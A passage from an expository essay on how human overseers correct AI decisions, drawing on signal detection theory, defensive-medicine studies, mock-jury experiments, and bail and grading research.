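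The volunteers adjusted their criteria in response to the aid, but by too little, a pattern researchers call *sluggish* adjustment. Their average criterion was −0.54 when the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 when it answered "blue", compared with ideal values of −1.19 and 1.19. Because the aid was right 93% of the time, people should have overruled it only when their own evidence against it was stronger than about 13 to 1. Their criteria imply that they overruled it when that evidence was only three or four to one.

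People could also produce averages like these without adjusting their criteria, by deferring to the aid on some pictures and ignoring it on others. Bartlett and McCarley found that this explanation fitted their data about equally well. They preferred the sluggish criterion because, under the alternative, deference had to vary from never to always across people, with no typical rate. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two accounts with numerical readings in place of dots. The best fit came from a mixture model in which people switch at random between adjusting their criterion and deferring outright.

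The distinction matters for oversight because an overseer with a sluggish criterion at least overrides the AI when their own evidence is strongest. If the overseer defers at random, their confidence doesn't affect which of the AI's errors they catch.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people worked with aids of different reliability on tasks of different difficulty. Their decisions fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The formula for the ideal criterion explains both findings. A more reliable aid raises the ratio in the numerator, and a harder task lowers the person's d′ in the denominator. In either case the criterion has to move further, so people who move it by roughly the same amount each time fall further below the best possible level.

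The effect on bail decisions could be large and uneven. Suppose the overseer with a d′ of 1.28 moves each criterion only half as far from the neutral midpoint as they should, roughly as the volunteers did. They then override 40 permits instead of three or four, and 28 of those 40 people are harmless. The number of flags they clear rises only from 62 to 81. Moving the criteria too little does most of its damage among the permits because harm is rare there, so the AI's decisions deserve the most weight when they are permits.

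Still, this overseer clears twice as many flags as they add. Sluggishness alone cannot explain probation officers who make 99% of their changes upward. A natural tendency to react more strongly to one kind of machine error does not explain them either. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) gave people in a simulated baggage-screening task an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. People answered "target present" faster with the miss-prone aid, but the two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy. The volunteers in these studies risked only a lost point for a miss, which may be their most important difference from judges.

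Aids can also change a person's criterion without improving their judgment. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an aid that was right 85% of the time, and whose errors were mostly false alarms, made people more willing to report a prohibited item but less accurate than they were without it.

The timing of an aid's advice may matter too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers in mammograms, with software marking suspicious areas. Students missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not rise. This is a gain in sensitivity, which a change of criterion alone could not produce. But Bartlett and McCarley cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on an aid to a similar degree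 whether it came first or second, so the benefit may depend on the task.

### Tests with current AI

The aids in most of these experiments were simulations with a chosen error rate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, instead used output from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, selected so that it was right 70% of the time. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups received the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The fifth group could explore the AI's evidence but got no recommendation.

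Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But each of the three groups that saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of the people working alone. The group that saw evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the people working alone. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

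As in the bail example, sensitivity was nearly the same but the mix of errors differed. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that recommendations lower people's standard of evidence. However, people working alone were very reluctant to report a theme, with a criterion of about 1.16, so if the AI reported themes more often than they did, following its advice in both directions would also have lowered the average criterion. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate criteria for cases where the AI answered yes and cases where it answered no, as in the contingent criterion model. Whether the lower criterion is a bias also depends on where the criterion should have been, since 1.16 is far from neutral.

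A much larger analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), treats the overseer's task as detecting wrong AI outputs, whichever way the AI errs, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. It covers ten datasets with 41,809 human judgments, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they mostly kept their own. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4, so they could barely tell good advice from bad.

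Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, hardly higher than that of the people who saw the advice. The gain in accuracy therefore also came mainly from a moved threshold. The tiebreakers sided with the AI more often, and it was right in most of the disagreements.

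Scores of this kind are poor at detecting one-way correction because they pool advice to flag with advice to permit. An overseer who accepts every flag and rejects many permits can have the same overall tendency to follow advice as one who rejects a few of each. Distinguishing the two overseers requires separate rates for flags and permits.

### When the curves have different spreads

The conclusion that the bail overseer mostly moved a threshold assumes that harmful and harmless cases vary equally, which is often false. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected data on how hit rates change with false-alarm rates in laboratory and diagnostic work. Plotted as *z* values, the results fell on straight lines, as the theory predicts, but the slopes varied, whereas the slope would always be 1 if the two kinds of case varied equally.

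In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 professional airport security screeners inspected images of bags, sometimes deciding as usual and sometimes under instructions to flag more readily. The instructions should have changed only the criterion, and eye tracking suggested that the screeners searched the images no differently, so d′ should have stayed the same, but it fell. A slope of about 0.6 would explain this. It would mean that the evidence varied more for bags with a prohibited item than for harmless bags, plausibly because some items are much harder to spot than others. In a second experiment with 124 officers, the estimated slope was 0.5.

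For such cases Sterchi and colleagues recommend a measure that includes the slope, *s*:

*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

If the slope in the bail example were 0.6, the same 92 overrides would raise *d*ₐ from 1.95 for the AI alone to 2.19 with the overseer, a sizable gain. Lowering the AI's threshold to a 19% false-alarm rate would then leave 28 misses instead of 21, eight more than with the overseer. If the slope were 1.2, the AI alone would miss 18 or 19 at that false-alarm rate, so adding the overseer would be slightly worse than lowering the threshold.

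A single hit rate and false-alarm rate do not determine the slope, so one pair of d′ values is not enough to conclude that an overseer adds nothing. An agency that keeps the AI's scores can avoid assuming a slope by moving the cutoff on past cases and counting the errors. In bail cases, however, it can count errors only among people the court released.

### A criterion that moves with the caseload

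The calculations also use a fixed criterion for the overseer, but the criterion can change with how often harm occurs. Kunar describes an experiment in which people searched images for targets. They missed 7% of targets when these appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. People seem to demand more evidence when a target is rare, which is a change of criterion. They also give up searching sooner, so they have less evidence to judge.

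An overseer who reviews only permits works under these conditions, since few of the people the AI permits are harmful. If overseers behave like the searchers, long runs of harmless cases should make them less likely to override a permit. They would then wrongly override fewer permits for harmless people but let more harmful people through. Probation officers and many judges do the opposite, so whatever pushes them toward caution must be strong enough to overcome this effect.

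Rare targets also complicate the evidence on second opinions. Kunar reports that when two people read mammograms separately, they missed fewer cancers because the usual shift toward a stricter criterion shrank. When they read them together in the same room, their sensitivity improved. But that work measured sensitivity with A′, which Sterchi and colleagues found to change with the criterion just as d′ does, so its separation of criterion effects from sensitivity effects is uncertain.

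Perceptual experiments suggest that people adjust to base rates least well when the evidence is weak, which is when base rates should count for more. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants set criteria further from the ideal as the images became fainter, and those with autism did as well as those without.

The shares of misses and correct permits that an overseer flags, *a* and *b*, may therefore change if the cases they review change. A trial with equal numbers of harmful and harmless files would probably overstate both. An update to the AI could also change them. If the updated AI missed fewer harmful people, such people would be rarer among its permits, and the overseer's criterion might shift even though nobody had changed their instructions.

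## Why overseers lean toward caution: blame, liability and defensive medicine

Fear of blame could be one reason overseers lean so strongly toward caution. A judge may read in the newspaper about a violent crime committed by someone they released, but they usually hear nothing more about a harmless defendant they jailed. If the two errors have such different consequences for the overseer, caution is a sensible response to the job, and better evidence or training won't remove it.

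### A threshold for each set of costs

Suppose an overseer thinks that a case has probability *p* of being harmful. Permitting it produces a miss with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a miss. Flagging it produces a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × C_M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to:

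*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). The AI in the running example is set as if a miss were 2.5 times as bad, so it in effect flags anyone with more than a 29% chance of being harmful.

Suppose society counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. The right threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. An overseer who personally loses 19 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm does best with a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Because of this extra caution, everyone whose chance of being harmful is between 5% and 20% is flagged, though society would prefer they weren't.

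An overseer can weigh a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm without fearing crime more than the rest of society does. Suppose a court blames its judges for every error it learns of, and blames them four times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, as society would want. If it learns of 95% of the misses but only 20% of the false alarms, a miss brings the judge an average of 4 × 0.95, or 3.8, units of blame and a false alarm brings 0.2, a ratio of 19 to 1. The judge then has a reason to lean toward caution because misses are much easier to discover, even though the blame for each known error is fair.

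The lean does a lot of damage in the running example. Take the overseer with a d′ of 1.28 from the signal detection model, and let this person correct in both directions, using the best criteria for each set of costs:

| | AI alone | Overseer with a 20% threshold | Overseer with a 5% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permits changed to flags | 0 | 37 | 228 |
| Flags changed to permits | 0 | 15 | 1 |
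| Misses left | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms left | 80 | 92 | 277 |
| Total harm, if a miss counts as 4 | 240 | 212 | 317 |

An overseer who weighs misses and false alarms as society does improves on the AI's decisions, but the same overseer, with the same skill, does worse than the AI alone once a miss hurts them personally 19 times as much as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% prevents 20 more misses but puts 185 more harmless people in jail.

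More than 99% of the second overseer's corrections add flags, although no rule prevents this person from clearing them. Cohen and colleagues found about the same share among federal probation officers. This doesn't show that the officers weigh misses at 19 to 1, because many of their overrides followed agency policy and other combinations of costs and cases could produce the same percentage.

To test whether blame causes the lean toward caution, a researcher would need to remove the blame and see whether the threshold moves. Courts offer few chances to do this. American judges can't be sued for damages over their rulings, so the blame they face comes from voters, colleagues and the press, and a researcher can't remove that for half of them. Doctors can be sued, but American military law has barred some of their patients from suing.

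### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

*Defensive medicine* is care that doctors give or withhold because they fear a lawsuit. The usual example is ordering a scan that the doctor expects to show nothing, which is equivalent to an overseer flagging an AI decision. If the patient is healthy, the insurer pays for the scan and the patient loses an afternoon, but the doctor loses almost nothing. If the doctor skips the scan and misses a tumor, the patient may sue.

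The best-known test is *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), which uses records from the Military Health System, the insurer of American service members and their families. Active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice, but their spouses and children can, even if they see the same doctor there. Any patient the system sends to a civilian hospital can also sue. The bar on service members' suits comes from *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision. The people affected by the bar include about 1.33 million active-duty members, according to *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a critical brief from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group.

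Military and civilian hospitals may treat everyone differently. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured the difference in care between active-duty patients on and off base, then subtracted the difference between the two kinds of hospital among patients who can sue in both. The remainder should be the effect of immunity.

Frakes and Gruber's appendix shows how this works for conditions that patients can't easily postpone, which they identified by how often admissions fall on a weekend. Patients with these conditions have less opportunity to choose their hospital. Among patients who could sue anywhere, treatment was about 3.2% less intensive on base than off. Among active-duty patients, it was about 6.6% less intensive. Immunity can explain only the extra 3.4%. When they compared patients of the same doctor, the extra reduction was 2.4%. This comparison is the closest to the threshold model because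 it suggests that the same doctor, with the same training and equipment, does more for a patient who could sue.

Active-duty patients treated on a base might still differ from those who go elsewhere in ways that the records don't capture, so Frakes and Gruber used the closure of base hospitals. Fifteen closed or became clinics during the study, for reasons unrelated to any patient's illness. After a closure, people living within 40 miles of the hospital were 23% less likely to receive inpatient care on any base. Active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which their families already had. Treatment of active-duty patients in the affected areas became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

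The main estimate is that immunity from lawsuits lowers inpatient spending by about 5%. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, adds that patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and endoscopies. This pattern fits the idea that worry about missing a diagnosis had led doctors to order tests on weaker grounds, since they would be expected to cut back most on tests once that worry was gone.

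The 5% is approximate, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. For conditions that patients can't postpone, the estimates range from about 2% to 4%, depending on the method. When Frakes and Gruber included children and people over 60, the estimates ranged from about 4% to 13%. A figure as low as 5% is also a little hard to reconcile with the closures. Only about 13% of active-duty patients changed to civilian care because of a closure, so an average rise of 3% to 4% would mean a far larger rise for those who moved, unless the closures changed care in other ways too. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive".

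The extra care was wasteful if it did not benefit patients. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable increase in deaths, unplanned readmissions or patient-safety incidents, such as complications of care, under immunity. If the 22% of tests that disappeared had been catching many serious illnesses, these outcomes should have worsened. But fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, and about 4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Because these outcomes were rare, a small increase in harm would be easy to miss, and NBER's summary describes the results on quality as not conclusive.

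The 5% also may not apply directly to other doctors. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so they don't gain from ordering another test, whereas many civilian doctors are paid for each one. Fear of lawsuits and the prospect of a fee might reinforce each other. Active-duty patients are also healthier than the general public, and it isn't clear whether doctors practice more or less defensively with healthy people.

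### When liability holds treatment back

Liability can also reduce some kinds of treatment. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, applied the same approach to childbirth and found that doctors who could not be sued performed more caesarean sections. MIT News reported an increase of about 4% over ten years.

Mothers who give birth on a base may differ from those who don't, so Frakes and Gruber compared births to the same mother under different liability rules and again used the base closures. Immunity raised the number of caesareans and the overall intensity of treatment during childbirth, again with no measurable harm to mothers or babies.

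The result surprised people because many assume that fear of lawsuits leads to unnecessary caesareans, since an obstetrician who waits too long may face an enormous claim over a child with brain damage. But a caesarean is major surgery, and a mother injured by one can point to something the doctor did. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about such "errors of commission" may treat less.

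The cost formula applies here unchanged. If operating counts as the flag, C_F is the cost of an unnecessary operation, and lawsuits over surgery raise it. Suppose a doctor would otherwise treat failing to perform a needed operation as four times as bad as performing an unnecessary one, which gives a threshold of 20%. If the threat of a lawsuit doubles C_F and leaves C_M the same, the threshold rises to 2/6, or 33%, and the doctor operates less often.

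In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod had found something similar with a different method, comparing American states that changed their malpractice laws between 1989 and 2001. Some states limited damages for pain and suffering, so doctors had less to lose, and caesareans and complications of labor increased. Other states ended a rule that let a patient collect the whole award from whichever defendant had the most money, often the hospital. Once each defendant had to pay in proportion to its share of the fault, doctors had more reason to worry about their own mistakes, and caesareans and complications fell.

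Given these studies, it is risky to predict from the nature of the job alone which way an overseer will lean. Greater liability seems to make doctors intervene more in hospital diagnosis but less in childbirth. In both cases, they move away from the error they expect to be held liable for. A bail judge whom newspapers attacked for jailing harmless people, but never for releasing dangerous ones, would have reason to override the AI in favor of release.

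### The dispute over size

Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine vary widely. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, was one of the earliest studies with a credible comparison group. It examined elderly Americans hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that passed reforms directly limiting doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, while deaths and complications barely changed.

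Later work on caps has been less encouraging to reformers. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2017) examined the states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. It found no significant effect on Medicare's hospital spending, and spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. One possible explanation is that doctors mainly dread the years of litigation and the damage to their reputation, in which case limiting the final award won't change their behavior much. Caps may also make doctors more willing to perform risky procedures, as the childbirth studies would suggest, and this would raise spending.

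*National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimated that defensive medicine cost the United States about $46 billion in 2008, around 2% of health spending. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the military study, similarly describes the practice as real but its effect on American health spending as limited.

Doctors report a much larger effect. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania for *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, when insurance premiums there were rising sharply. Of these specialists, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. Most said they ordered extra tests and referrals, but 42% had also restricted their practice, such as by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated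 problems. So the doctors reported doing both more and less than they otherwise would, depending on which error worried them.

The 93% and the 5% are compatible because the first counts doctors and the second measures spending. A doctor who orders one needless scan a month counts toward the 93%, however little the scan adds to the hospital's bill. Tests are also cheap compared with days in a hospital bed. In the military study, testing differed by 22% but spending differed by only 5%.

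Surveys also count decisions that fear of a lawsuit influenced but didn't determine. Rothberg, Class and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services*, asked 36 hospital doctors to rate how defensive each of their own past orders had been. The doctors rated 28% of the orders as at least partly defensive, and these made up 13% of costs. Orders they rated as entirely defensive made up 2.9% of costs. A natural experiment, which compares patients under different rules that the researcher didn't set, detects only the orders that doctors stop placing when the liability is removed. Most partly defensive orders presumably have some other justification, so doctors would still place them.

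Doctors who want lower malpractice premiums also have some reason to exaggerate how much defensive medicine they practice, and few people can say with confidence what they would have done without the risk of being sued.

But natural experiments can underestimate the effect. A military doctor who sees service members in the morning and their families in the afternoon may treat both with the same habits, and may have learned those habits in a civilian hospital where every patient could sue. If some caution carries over to patients who can't sue, comparing the two groups misses it. Doctors who are immune from lawsuits also still face professional discipline and the disapproval of colleagues, so the 5% is the effect of removing only one source of blame.

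For oversight, the effect on spending is an awkward measure of the lean toward caution because it depends on how many cases lie between the two thresholds and how much they cost to treat. Doctors could lower their threshold from 20% to 5% and add almost nothing to spending if few patients had a risk in that range. In the running example, the same change adds 191 flags because the overseer remains uncertain about hundreds of the people whom the AI permits. An agency therefore can't assume from the 5% effect on spending in medicine that its own staff will flag 5% too many people.

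### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

The studies so far concern doctors deciding on their own. An AI adds to a malpractice case a record of a second opinion that the doctor followed or rejected. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, reports that some hospitals permanently archive the AI's findings with the images. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imagers named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

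Few malpractice cases involving AI have gone to court, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran one such experiment with more than 1,300 participants and published it in NEJM AI in June 2025. Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that radiologists could end up worse off than if they had made the same mistake without AI.

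In one of the cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Jurors were more lenient if the AI had missed it too. They were also more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong, perhaps because an error rate makes it easier to see why a competent doctor might disregard a warning.

So the blame for a miss depends on the AI's decision, whereas the simple cost formula gives each type of error a single penalty. Suppose the overseer's penalty is normally 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, but 1.5 times as large if the error came from overruling the AI. After the AI permits a case, the penalty for wrongly flagging it is 1.5, so the threshold for adding a flag is 1.5/(1.5 + 19), or about 7%. After the AI flags a case, the penalty for wrongly clearing it is 28.5, so the overseer should clear the flag only if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + 28.5), or about 3%.

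The extra penalty therefore makes the overseer more reluctant to correct the AI in either direction. It discourages overriding flags the most, because the penalty for wrongly clearing a flag was already high. When the AI permits something, the extra penalty weakens the overseer's lean toward caution, because an overseer who shares an error with the AI is partly shielded from blame, as a judge may be when following a recommendation to release. If jurors think like those in the experiment, liability gives radiologists a strong reason to leave the AI's false alarms in place and a weaker reason to add flags of their own.

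Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI. As a result, he says, patients suffer anxiety and undergo further tests, and everyone else pays more for healthcare. Most of C_F therefore falls on people who have no part in the decision.

Penn State's article describes a follow-up experiment that the team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the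 radiologist read the scan first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times.

The jurors judged the two cases differently, even though the mistake and the injury were identical. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of the 142 people who read about the single reading (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about the double reading (52.9%).

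The experiment doesn't show whether jurors valued the second look or the fact that the first came before the AI's result. The difference might matter to hospitals, since reading everything twice costs more than reading it in a different order.

The effect on an overseer's threshold could still be small. If the cost of wrongly clearing a flag fell in proportion to the share of jurors who sided with the patient, the 28.5 above would drop to about 20. The overseer would then clear flags when the chance of harm was below about 5%, instead of 3%. An overseer who weighed costs as society does would clear them when it was below 20%.

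### Following advice as a defense

People seem to blame overseers for overruling an AI whether or not it had issued a warning. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

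Legal scholars had warned that doctors would be safest sticking to standard care whatever the AI advised. If so, a doctor who rejected the unusual dose should have come out well ahead of one who accepted it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding Germans and a group of German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the doctors' opinions stand in for those of the people who would matter most in a real case. The average ratings were:

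| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought worse of the doctor who rejected standard advice than of the one who accepted it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it gave the doctor little or no protection, even though the patient then got the ordinary treatment. In the 2020 sample, rejecting the unusual dose made the doctor look slightly less reasonable.

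Tacconelli and colleagues treat the new American results as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and only 0.71 in 2023. The two studies recruited separate samples, which may explain some of the difference. Americans may also have grown more comfortable with doctors who overrule a machine. Anyone who designs an oversight process around jurors' present attitudes should expect them to change.

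The doses don't correspond neatly to flags and permits, since neither dose is obviously the cautious choice once an AI has recommended five times the usual amount. But the experiments add evidence that people may punish someone simply for overriding an AI. This would discourage good corrections along with bad ones, even for an overseer who doesn't lean toward either flagging or permitting.

The patient is harmed in every one of these invented cases, which is natural for malpractice research because there would be no lawsuit without an injury. But this leaves out the radiologist who follows an AI's false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy, and the one who correctly dismisses a flag. The experiments measure how the AI's output changes the legal consequences of a miss, but they provide little evidence about the consequences of a false alarm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, an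 overseer also has to consider how likely harm is. A doctor who is sure that the AI is wrong may do better to overrule it, even if a jury would forgive the doctor for following it.

### Harsh scores, lenient scores

To test whether people correct an AI's two kinds of error differently, an experiment has to vary the direction of the error while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

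Goulas and colleagues showed each teacher one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the score came from a colleague or from an AI, and asked them what grade the work deserved.

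The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off:

| | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade under the AI label than under the human label. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

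If a harsh score is like a flag and a lenient one is like a permit, participants were more likely to leave a false alarm uncorrected when it came from the AI than when it came from a colleague, but the same was not true of misses. This is half of one-way correction, and it appeared among people with very little at stake. No real student would receive the grade, nobody could sue, and the only reward was a half-euro donation to charity for finishing the survey. Fear of blame therefore can't fully explain why people leave an AI's harsh decisions alone.

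On average, teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the score they saw was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whoever it was attributed to. They leaned toward generosity overall, and the AI label made them less generous. Part of the generosity may come from the scale, because a teacher who starts from a fair grade of 2 has much more room to be generous than one who starts from 8. The experiment shows that teachers will probably correct an AI's harsh grades less than they would correct a colleague's, but it doesn't show that teachers who check an AI's grades will be harsh.

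Even the contrast between harsh and lenient scores is less sharp than it looks, because the estimate for lenient scores is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, in either direction. Better evidence for the contrast comes from a separate test, in which Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed by the direction of the error, and that the difference was statistically significant.

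They also asked teachers for their opinions of whoever had given the score, and concluded that these opinions explain much of the effect. In their account, teachers let the harsh AI score stand because they saw the AI as able, and to a lesser extent because they saw it as responsible for the grade. The explanation based on responsibility would fit with the mock juries, since someone who thinks the AI will be held responsible for a decision has less reason to change it. But the teachers gave these opinions after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The explanation based on ability is also hard to reconcile with the ratings, in which teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both scenarios.

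The effect seemed strongest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are too uncertain to rely on. If they are real, an agency that picks its most technically confident staff to oversee an AI could be picking those least inclined to challenge the AI's harsher decisions.

The list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to work out, which helps isolate the effect of the label. Most oversight has no such list, as when a teacher marks an essay or a judge reads a file. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity and time pressure could make people rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment.

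## Do overrides add information? Evidence from bail and child welfare

An overseer who overrides a risk tool may know something the tool doesn't, or may only want to flag more people. Court records can help researchers distinguish the two, provided they can estimate what detained people would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm had scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. Defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, got a recommendation to detain. All others got a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

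The law in this city makes judges' performance easier to measure than in most courts. Bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again. A judge therefore can't justify bad predictions by citing another purpose, such as punishment.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A strict judge may see little misconduct among released defendants because so few risky people get out. To separate skill from caution, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 75% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different threshold will match it exactly. A judge with useful extra information will do better than the algorithm,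 and one who adds mistakes will do worse. By this test, the overseer in the running example, who only adds flags, would show almost no skill despite halving the number of misses.

Applying the comparison to real judges requires outcomes nobody observed, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues rely on the judges' rotating shifts, which made the assignment of judges close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants.

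Imagine a judge who released everyone with a score below some cutoff. The misconduct rate among those people would be the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same group. Few judges are that lenient, so Angelova and colleagues estimate the rate in several steps:

1. They take all defendants below a cutoff and plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants the judge released.
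2. They fit a straight line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the expected misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
3. They repeat this for other cutoffs, which produces a curve for the algorithm at release rates from just under 70% to 100%.
4. They compare each judge with the curve at that judge's own release rate, allowing for the fact that some judges heard few cases.

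For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. For all defendants, it gives 14.7%.

This finding depends mostly on random assignment. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only have assumed the best or the worst about how everyone in detention would have behaved if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

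### Which way the judges corrected

The judges were free to override the algorithm in either direction, and they did so in similar numbers:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge followed it | Judge overrode it | Share overridden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 2,721 | 3,142 | 54% |

Judges overrode the algorithm in both directions, and about 55% of the 6,926 overrides were toward detention. Judges rejected a much larger share of detention recommendations than of release recommendations, but the algorithm recommended release more than five times as often.

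These counts depend on how the study treats money bail. When a judge set bail, Angelova and colleagues count the case as a release if the defendant eventually paid and got out, and as a detention if the defendant couldn't pay. They defend this by citing Ouss and Stevenson's finding that money bail doesn't change how released defendants behave, which suggests that bail mostly serves as an indirect way to release or detain.

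But 82% of the defendants whose release counts as a lenient override had to pay to get out. The algorithm never recommends money bail, yet about a third of the low-risk defendants who were released also had to pay. If any demand for money counted as the cautious action, whether or not the defendant could pay it, there would be roughly 12,800 overrides toward caution and about 500 toward leniency. By that measure, the judges would look almost as one-sided as the federal probation officers in Cohen and colleagues' study.

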